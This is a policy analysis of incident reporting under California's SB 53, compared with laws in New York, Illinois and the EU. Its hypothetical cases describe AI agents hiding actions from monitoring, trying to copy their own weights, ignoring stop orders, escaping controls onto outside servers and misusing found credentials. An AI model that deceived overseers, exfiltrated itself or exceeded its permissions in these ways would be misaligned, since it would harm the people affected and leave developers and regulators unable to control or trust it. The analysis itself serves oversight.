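A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* said that the theft of model weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure. Very few companies have frontier models to steal, so reports of theft would be unlikely to overwhelm an agency. Unauthorised access is probably more common, since it could include an employee opening a file without permission, and reporting every case would waste officials' time. But legislators could have excluded those cases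 without making injury a condition of reporting. The RAISE Act, a similar New York bill then awaiting the governor's decision, covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have done. That test would cover the theft of model weights but not an employee opening a file without permission.

Reports required only after an injury could still tell the state something new, although critics could also argue, with some justification, that it would already know about most of the events. Officials would hear about an explosion that killed 60 people without a report, but they may well need one to learn that a model planned it, since only the developer might have the conversation in which the model did so. Injuries from a loss of control may also be too minor to reach the news.

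The delay until someone is injured is a more serious problem. The legislature wrote in its findings that reporting would let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Under the enacted law, however, neither a new capability nor a theft that gives criminals access to one is reportable. If an agency heard about stolen weights within days, it could warn hospitals, utilities and other likely targets. A report that arrives after the first injury is too late to prevent that attack, though it can help prevent another.

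The deception rule can give the state early warning, but it applies only when the model was deceptive, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an event is. A thief can steal weights without any deception by the model, and an agent can break through a firewall openly. A better rule would also apply the test of materially increased catastrophic risk to stolen weights and loss of control, and require a report after either an injury or a clear increase in risk. The list of reportable events would still be short, and it would include the most important near misses.

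### What other California rules cover

SB 53 states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws, so an event that is not a critical safety incident may still be reportable under another law. Other California rules cover some of the harms in the table, though they mostly collect different information.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is the closest to the case of the chatbot's advice. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53. It applies to chatbots that provide something like a social relationship. Their operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will give officials a rough measure of how often users are in distress, but they would not include the man who stopped taking his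 heart medicine, and the law does not require operators to report deaths.

The rules for driverless cars are much closer to the reporting system that the working group described. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's roads must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles any collision that causes death, injury or property damage, however minor, whether or not the software caused it. Such a broad rule is manageable partly because collisions are easy to recognise. Harmful conversations with a chatbot are harder to identify, which justifies a narrower rule but not a threshold of 51 victims or $1 billion.

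The state's data breach law requires businesses to notify people whose personal information has been stolen. Under it, a developer would have to disclose the theft of customer records but not the theft of a model's weights.

Existing law requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. Legislators could learn from it that the benefits agency's system existed, but not whom the system had harmed. Someone would still have to notice that the rejected claims came mostly from one group.

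These rules leave out most harms from general-purpose models. The same frontier model could be involved in a doubled drug dose, a large investment loss and a wrongful arrest, but no single California office would receive reports of all three.

### How the definition can change

Each year the Department of Technology makes recommendations about which models and developers the law should cover, but not about the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". It has to consider federal and international thresholds, consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and aim for definitions of coverage that outsiders can verify. It can recommend that more companies report, but the law does not require it to consider whether they should report more kinds of event.

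Earlier bills had the same gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, amendments to that bill would have let a new state division update its definition of covered models from 2027. The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The trade groups objected that this gave an official without subject expertise too much power over the law's scope, and legislators replaced that power with the department's recommendations. Neither power extended to the list of reportable events, although the working group had suggested that policymakers consider letting agencies expand it.

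Any change to the list therefore needs a new statute, with one partial exception. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as an alternative to the state's if the federal requirements are equivalent or stricter. If it designated a federal rule with a longer list of events, developers could choose to follow either that rule or California's.

To add an event to the list, lawmakers would need evidence that it was causing harm, and SB 53 is unlikely to provide much. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier, but it doesn't encourage them to report lesser harms, whatever the model. Members of the public can also report, but only through a form with a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A patient who received a doubled dose from a clinic's AI assistant, for example, would have no good answer to that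 question.

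## Who reports, and what makes them report

SB 53 broadly follows the working group's hybrid system. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and anyone else may. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the working group's advice on combining mandatory and voluntary reporting and wrote that the bill incorporated it. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested requiring reports from the parts of the AI industry "where information gathering is most critical" and offering incentives for voluntary reports elsewhere. SB 53 offers few incentives for voluntary reports, and its penalties apply to only some of the companies that must report.

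### Duties, permissions and penalties

| Who | Duty or permission under SB 53 | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | Must report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Other frontier developers | Must report | None in SB 53 |
| Businesses that build on or deploy models | May report, as members of the public | None |
| Members of the public | May report | None |
| Employees of frontier developers | May report; those with safety duties have special protection from retaliation | None |

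SB 53's penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer", so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, describes the penalty the same way. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state might punish a smaller developer under those.

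Few companies can afford to train a frontier model on revenue of less than $500 million, but a young laboratory could do it with investors' money. The revenue test is based on the preceding year, so a developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would also face no fine for hiding an incident in December 2027.

Before the final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the working group's warning that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Their argument applies well to the penalty, since an incident can be just as dangerous when the developer has little revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would apply to smaller developers without ruining them.

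A business that adapts somebody else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer. The definition requires the business itself to use, or plan to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and most adaptations use far less.

### What members of the public can see

Anyone can submit a report confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But very few people outside a developer will observe a reportable event, because users see a model's output and most of the evidence of a critical safety incident isn't in the output.

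A theft of model weights may leave traces in the developer's access logs, which customers cannot read. If the thieves later use the model to hurt someone, the victim probably won't know about the theft. A model that deceives its developer does so inside the developer's own systems. Survivors of a catastrophe would seldom know that a model had helped plan it.

Loss of control is the easiest kind of incident for an outsider to notice. A nurse might see a patient get hurt after an agent ignores an order to stop. Even then, she may not know which company's model the product uses, or whether that model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

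The public channel is more useful to specialists. A company that suffers a cyberattack might find signs of an AI agent in its server logs, and a security researcher might find stolen weights for sale. But researchers who test models themselves have a reason to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or lawsuits. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation, but SB 53 does not provide one.

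A well-informed report from the public may also go unread, because Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. This spares its staff from having to review many complaints about chatbots, but they may miss a rare important report.

Most people would not think of telling the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer, and only 10% to a government agency (some told more than one). If people treat AI products similarly, most complaints will go to the business that runs the app, some to the model's developer, and very few to Cal OES.

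When frontier developers release a new model, SB 53 requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. It doesn't require them to ask about harm or to investigate what people tell them. Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always include a question about what had happened.

### Hospitals, banks and other deployers

The businesses that receive most complaints have no duty to pass them on. Suppose a hospital controls its ventilation with an agent that a software company built on a frontier model. The agent ignores an order to stop and shuts off the air, injuring a patient. This would presumably count as a loss of control. The hospital complains to the software company, which restricts the agent's permissions and closes the case. The model's developer never hears about the incident, so it hasn't discovered anything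 it must report. Cal OES doesn't learn of the incident either, even though everyone has complied with SB 53.

Health officials could still hear about the patient, because hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, as Wei and Heim note. But the officials might record a ventilation failure without learning that an AI agent caused it, and another hospital using the same agent would then get no warning.

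A bank would have fewer incidents to report, because most of its losses would not involve an injury. It could still hold part of the evidence of a catastrophe. If AI agents acting without human oversight stole $150 million from each of ten banks in one coordinated attack, the total of $1.5 billion would exceed the law's threshold, but no single bank's loss would come close. If the thieves ran the model on their own computers, its developer might know nothing about the attack. Somebody would have to collect information from several banks to see how large it was.

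Hospitals and banks can report voluntarily, but voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for a legal requirement. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal obligation to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. A hospital that reports an AI failure may also face questions about why it let an AI agent control its ventilation.

The main argument against a duty for deployers is its cost. Thousands of businesses would have to learn a rule that few of them would ever use. CISA expected learning the rule to be the biggest expense of its own cyber reporting requirements. California could reduce the cost by copying the medical device rules, under which a hospital reports most injuries to the manufacturer. A business would tell its supplier about any injury it suspected an AI system had contributed to, and the supplier would tell the model's developer.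 The developer would decide whether the event was reportable, so the business would not need to know what counts as a critical safety incident. Developers could also write this requirement into their contracts without a new law.

The trade groups wanted the bill to exempt frontier developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exemption, but it also doesn't require the companies that modify models to report.

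### Employees and contractors

A developer's employees can see access logs and monitoring records that outsiders cannot. Those with safety duties ("covered employees" under SB 53) can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause, but not proof. Hiding a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so an employee who knows of a hidden incident can report it to the Attorney General.

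If the company punishes her, she can sue, but she has to show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. This protection is fairly strong, since employers can usually find some other complaint about an employee they want to dismiss. The court can also temporarily block the punishment and order the company to pay her legal fees.

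Cal OES is not on the list of people and agencies that a covered employee can safely warn. If she used Cal OES's public form instead of contacting the Attorney General, she would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who disclose violations of the law, but many dangerous incidents involve no violation. Employees without safety duties have the same problem wherever they report. For example, an engineer who works on a chatbot's interface would not be a covered employee, but she might find evidence that a model had deceived its developer.

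Contractors have even less protection. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that covering them would improve accountability but require developers to set up more reporting channels. The bill covered contractors until the final amendments removed them. The Assembly committee pointed out that this left out auditors and red-teamers (specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses). They are among the few outsiders who might see a model deceive its developer.

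### The price of silence

Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report. Someone injured in an unreported incident cannot sue over the missing report, though she may have other claims. Fines depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify whether a company that hides one incident for a year has committed one violation or many.

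For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that could count as large, $1 million is what the company takes in every 17 and a half hours. A developer with $10 billion would earn it in 53 minutes. Other bills set much higher limits:

- The July version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million.
- New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations.
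- SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. For a training run that cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, though they applied to violations involving harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The trade groups thought even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation without punishment. This would be reasonable for a mistake on a form, and a court can already consider how minor the mistake was. But a company that hid an incident would avoid most of the risk of punishment, because it could wait until the state found out and then file the missing report.

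A state lawsuit against a developer that concealed an incident would attract publicity and might worry customers, who may care more about the concealment than about the incident. For the biggest developers, this is probably a stronger deterrent than the $1 million fine.

### A clock that starts at discovery

A developer has to report a critical safety incident only after discovering it, and the reporting section doesn't require developers to look for incidents. A more careful developer can therefore end up with more legal obligations and more bad news to disclose. Suppose two developers each run 10,000 coding agents. One searches its logs every week and finds that an agent tried to copy its own weights and disguised the attempt, so it may now have a duty to report. The other never searches its logs and has no duty, even if its agents did the same thing.

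Large frontier developers have an indirect duty to look for critical safety incidents. Their published frameworks must describe how they identify these incidents, and a company that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million. For example, a developer that promised weekly searches and then stopped them would be breaking the law. But each company writes its own framework and can make its commitments vague. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have this duty.

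The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, companies that sign the code agree to watch for serious incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, downstream developers and other outsiders clear ways to report incidents to them. In the ventilation case, the software company would at least have known where to send the hospital's complaint. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

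SB 53 also leaves "discovering" undefined. A company might claim it discovered an incident only when its lawyers decided the event qualified, weeks after an engineer first saw the logs. Companies have taken advantage of similar gaps. Wei and Heim describe a study of state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting. Companies did not report such breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

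California could close its own gap by starting the reporting period when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident. Developers would then report more false alarms, but there are so few frontier developers that Cal OES could probably manage them.

### No reward for coming forward

A pilot who reports an honest mistake can avoid a penalty, but SB 53 offers developers nothing similar. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist or a rival can't get a copy that way. The federal law on cyberattacks stops courts from admitting reports as evidence, but SB 53 does not. It also doesn't stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

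This matters most when the developer is at fault. Suppose an agent injures someone after its developer skipped a safeguard promised in its framework. If the company reports the injury, the Attorney General may discover the broken promise and seek a fine of up to $1 million. If the company stays silent and the state finds out, it could owe up to $2 million in total for the broken promise and the missing report. Silence costs less on average if the chance of being caught is below 50%, assuming the Attorney General always seeks the maximum fines and counting no other costs.

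Few companies would decide on this basis alone, and the chance of being caught is higher because employees might talk. But a company that followed its framework has less to lose by reporting than one that did not follow it, so the reports that reach Cal OES may make developers look more careful than they are.

The state could correct this by waiving the fine when a company inadvertently breaches its framework and reports promptly. The state would lose little money, since the fine is small, and might learn about failures it would otherwise miss. If the waiver also covered deliberate breaches, a company could ignore its framework and avoid the fine by reporting the consequences.

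### What is known about compliance

In November 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute looked for published procedures for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The institute had supported SB 53, but others could easily check its finding because it concerned public documents.

The companies may still have had private procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, with staff on call and thresholds for escalating a problem. As an example, it said it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much and restored an earlier one. The example shows that OpenAI could respond to a fault, but not that it would have told a government about one.

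Two of the companies had made narrower commitments to inform governments. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's usual standard. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. Both commitments concerned what a model could do, not harm it had already caused. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities, but the institute could not establish how they used the agreement.

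Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish their approach to critical safety incidents, so the institute's findings are a baseline from before the law. It is harder to tell whether developers report the incidents. As of November 2026, there seemed to be no public record of a developer filing a report under SB 53. That could mean no reportable incident had occurred, developers had not noticed or reported one, or Cal OES had received reports and kept them confidential. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the most prominent candidate, the Hugging Face breach, did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's view.

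Some people close to the law want the state to get more information. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the working group's three leaders and now works at Anthropic.

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a framework, not an incident report. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards its framework required for that category. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or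 sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The dispute suggests that a company can reduce its legal exposure by writing an unclear framework, unless a court interprets the ambiguity against the company.

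The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Such secrecy is normal, but it leaves other developers unsure how strictly the state will enforce SB 53. The Midas Project could make its case by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report published alongside the model. If a developer failed to report an incident, a watchdog would have no such documents and would probably need someone inside the company to reveal it.

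## What a report must say, and when it is due

A developer that has decided it must report an incident under SB 53 has very little to write. The California Legislature told Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that covers four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

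### A report that meets the requirements

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its own software, and the agent hides some of its activity from the company's monitoring system. The company decides that this is reportable deception and files the following report, which is invented:

> Date: 4 March 2026.
>
> Why the incident qualifies: A frontier model deceived us to avoid our monitoring. We were not testing it for deception at the time, and we believe the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.
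>
> Description: An AI agent hid some of its actions from our monitoring system during routine engineering work. We have stopped the agent and are reviewing our safeguards.
>
> Internal use: Yes.

These 70 or so words cover all four items. An official who read them would know that something worrying had happened, but not how worrying it was or whether it was over. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list the questions that the Hugging Face breach left open, some of which came from the researcher Stephen Casper. Most of them apply equally well here. An investigator would still need to know:

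- which model the agent used, and how its safeguards differed from those on models the public can use
- what the company had told the agent to do, and whether its instructions put pressure on it to succeed at any cost
- what the agent hid, and how
- how long the deception lasted before anyone noticed, and whether the monitoring system or a lucky engineer caught it
- whether the company had seen similar behaviour before
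- how hard it was to stop the agent, and whether any harm is continuing
- whether anyone outside the company was affected, and when the company told them
- what the company will change before it uses the model this way again

The answers could change what the incident means. If the monitoring system raised an alarm within a minute, the safeguards partly worked. If an engineer found the hidden activity by chance three weeks later, other agents may be doing the same thing undetected.

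Cal OES could add questions to its form, since the law lists what the reporting mechanism must include and doesn't rule out anything else. But SB 53 gives the agency no express power to make a developer answer them or hand over documents. The law does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Still, a report of two vague sentences is unlikely to contain anything false.

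Of the four items, the question about internal use is probably the most valuable. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers often have more capable models in-house than they have released, and may run them with fewer safeguards. If the answer is yes, officials know that the incident may involve a model nobody outside the company has been able to examine.

Explaining why the incident qualifies is more awkward, because the company must state a legal conclusion, such as that it lost control of its model, in a document that SB 53 does not keep out of court. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, reproduced online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 has no such statement, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to describe the event as blandly as possible.

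There is still a good case for a short first report. In the days after an incident, engineers should be containing the damage instead of filling in forms, and much of what they believe will turn out to be wrong. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest that, where fast reporting would get in the way, developers send a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. SB 53 requires the simple notice but not the thorough report.

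### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. That is long enough to write a fairly detailed account, but the company could supply the four required items in an hour.

The deadline is shorter if a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then disclose the incident within 24 hours of discovering the danger. This duty concerns future harm, so a past injury does not trigger it by itself. But a critical safety incident must already have occurred, which in most cases means somebody has been hurt.

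Under the 24-hour rule in both California and Illinois, the notice goes to "an authority" appropriate to the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A developer whose model was helping someone attack a hospital might call the FBI, and one that had found a plot to release a pathogen might call the health department. Cal OES may be an appropriate recipient in some cases, but California's law doesn't require the developer to choose it. Summaries of the rule can be misleading on this point. For example, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* suggests that the Illinois notice goes to the same two state offices as an ordinary report.

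This flexibility makes sense, because police can stop an attack and a reporting office usually can't. But Cal OES may not hear about the most urgent incidents until later. SB 53 does not require the authority that receives the report to forward it to Cal OES, or specify what the developer must tell that authority.

The law is also slightly unclear about whether a developer that gives the 24-hour notice must file an ordinary report too. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the faster notice is required in addition to the ordinary report or that it replaces it. The first reading is more plausible, because the legislature wanted Cal OES to review incidents, and it could not review one that was reported only in a phone call to a police department. A developer could avoid the question by filing both.

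### Corrections are optional

A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to. Suppose a company reports that an agent escaped its controls and injured one person, then finds a month later that the agent had been running on outside servers the whole time and had injured six more people. If those injuries belong to the same incident, the reporting section does not require the company to tell Cal OES about them. The company could argue that it met its duty with the first report, even though that report turned out to be badly wrong.

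A company that must report every new finding may investigate less thoroughly so that it has less to report. Optional corrections avoid this problem, but the state could also reduce it by requiring an update only when a company learns that an earlier statement was materially wrong or that the harm was much greater than it had thought.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to preserve evidence of an incident. They must keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but this requirement doesn't cover the logs an investigator would want. The European code warns that information about an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it before learning what happened. Companies that sign the code therefore agree to track relevant information before an incident occurs. They also keep their incident reports for at least five years, according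 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, but both have shorter deadlines. Their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a 72-hour deadline for disclosing safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace much of the bill with California's language. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her proposal, like SB 53, gave companies 15 days and applied only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators accepted most of her changes but kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a requirement to report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

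New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has. A court would probably reject the argument that "or" lets a company wait for a firm determination, because that reading would make the second half of the rule pointless. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and contains the same four items as a California report.

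New York's office, unlike Cal OES, can also make rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. If the first reports had too little detail, New York officials could therefore try to require more by rule, whereas California would probably need a new statute. The amendments weakened New York's law in other ways, such as by cutting its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

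Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It starts the 72 hours only from the facts that support a reasonable belief, which avoids New York's "or". Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The reporting form must cover all four of California's items, but the sentence on what a developer's disclosure "shall include" omits internal use. This looks like a drafting error, since the form will presumably cover internal use anyway.

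Both states also copied California's 24-hour rule and its optional amended reports. A developer can therefore send New York or Illinois a report as short as the invented one above, but must send it sooner than in California.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

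The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the act, and a company that doesn't sign it must meet the act's requirements by other means. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists events that signatories must report, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Serious injury to one person is enough to require a report, and the injury does not have to come from a theft, a weapon or a loss of control. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it.

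Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the deadline depends on the type of event. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the longest deadline as 15 days. It also describes what a report must contain and what happens afterward, and the code's requirements on both go well beyond the American laws.

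| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in late 2026 | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| What starts the clock | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of a serious incident |
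| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, internal use | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, but the state may add requirements | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

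A company usually can't explain the root cause of an incident within two days, so the follow-up reports are an essential part of the European system. They are also more burdensome, because an incident that took a year to resolve would require about a dozen updates, some with little to add.

### One theft under four sets of rules

The following invented case shows how far apart the deadlines can be. In it, the developer is subject to all three state laws, sells its model in the EU and has signed the code.

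1. On 1 March 2027, the developer learns that hackers have copied the weights of its frontier model.
2. On 1 April, somebody uses the model to break into the control system of a Californian factory and switch off a safety guard. A machine crushes a worker's hand.
3. At noon on 5 April, police show the developer evidence from the factory that points strongly to its model.
4. On 19 April, the developer's engineers confirm that the attackers used the stolen copy.

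| Report | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU, on the theft | 1 March | 6 March |
| EU, updates on the theft | 6 March, if the company files on the last day | 3 April, 1 May and every four weeks after that |
| New York | Noon on 5 April | Noon on 8 April |
| Illinois | Noon on 5 April | Noon on 8 April |
| EU, on the injury | 5 April | 20 April at the latest |
| California | 19 April | 4 May |

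None of the three states requires a report in March, because nobody has been hurt yet. The EU's deadline for reporting the theft falls 26 days before the attack, when officials could still warn likely targets. Officials in New York and Illinois learn of the incident a week after the injury. Officials in California, where the worker was hurt, may not learn of it until 33 days after the injury.

The California deadline depends on what "discovering" means. If the developer discovered the incident on 5 April, when the police showed it their evidence, its report is due on 20 April. But the developer has a decent argument for 4 May, because SB 53 has no rule about reasonable belief and the link to its model was still unproven on 5 April.

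The injury does not trigger the 24-hour rule in any state, because it has already happened. If the engineers had found a message while confirming the theft at noon on 19 April, showing that the thieves were about to attack a hospital, the developer would have had until noon on 20 April to alert the police or another suitable authority. In the EU, the deadline would have been earlier if the thieves had irreversibly disrupted a power grid instead of a factory. If the developer had learned of its model's role in that attack on 5 April, it would have had to report by 7 April.

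The three states may receive nothing after the first reports they receive about the theft. If the police recovered every copy of the weights and the incident ended on 30 June, the EU would receive a final report by 29 August, including an account of how the thieves got in.

### Accepting a federal rule instead

A developer could also have to report the same incident to the federal government one day, and SB 53 has a procedure for avoiding the duplication. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document has to meet two conditions:

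- It sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

To use the federal rule, a developer declares its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violating the federal standard also violates SB 53. This arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the federal rule's designation, which it must do if the rule no longer meets the conditions.

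Because guidance documents are eligible, California could turn voluntary federal advice into a binding rule for any company that chose to rely on it. The state could also lose information, because the federal rule does not have to require reports to California and a developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting only to the federal government. New York prevents this by requiring companies that use its version of the procedure to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

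Illinois has the strictest conditions because the federal rule must also require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal system that met California's and New York's conditions might therefore not meet Illinois's, and a developer would then still have to file a separate report there.

The closest existing candidate is CISA's rule on cyberattacks, which was still awaiting final approval in November 2026. Its proposed 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's. But the rule probably doesn't qualify, because it concerns attacks on critical infrastructure organisations, whatever tools the attackers used, and would not cover a model deceiving its developer.

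### Whether federal law has overridden SB 53

Congress could also override state AI laws without creating a replacement reporting system. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so its reporting duty could disappear. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a defence contract required a company to keep an incident secret, the company might not have to report it to California.

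The federal government has opposed state regulation of AI but does not seem to have overridden SB 53. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit could stop California from enforcing one.

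Congress had not acted by July 2026, when Pritzker complained that it and the President had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses. So in late 2026 there was apparently no federal reporting system for Cal OES to designate and no federal law overriding California's.

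### Fragmented reporting

The working group had warned that reporting could become fragmented, and from January 2027 a single incident may require reports to four offices in three states and one in Brussels. The states have avoided the worst of this problem by defining a critical safety incident identically, so a developer's lawyers need to answer the hardest question, whether an event qualifies, only once. California and Illinois also bar their local governments from adding their own rules.

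Companies can handle most of the remaining differences easily. A developer that has written a report for New York within 72 hours can also send it to Cal OES the same day, although California allows 15 days. The 15-day deadline will matter mainly to companies that want to delay, and to any frontier developer that the other two laws don't cover. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but that probably includes any model sold nationwide.

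Fragmentation may be a bigger problem for governments. The three states will hold separate files on the same event, and a company that corrects its report in one state does not have to correct it in the others. If New York uses its power to require more information after an incident, its financial regulator could know more than Cal OES about an accident in a California laboratory.

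## Which agency receives reports, and what it can do with them

Unlike New York and Illinois, California has incident reports go only to an emergency agency, Cal OES. Cal OES can read the reports and pass them to certain officials, but it can't make a developer answer questions or fix anything. Much of what SB 53 can achieve therefore depends on whether Cal OES shares the reports and what others do with them.

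### The possible recipients

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its own software. The agent finds passwords for a cloud company's servers, uses them for a week, and disguises its activity as routine backups. The developer decides this is reportable deception. Two rival developers rent servers from the same cloud company.

If the agent had damaged a hospital or a power station, the obvious place to report it would be a health or energy regulator, whose staff know those systems and may have powers over the companies that run them. It is harder to say which regulator is responsible for an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own computers.

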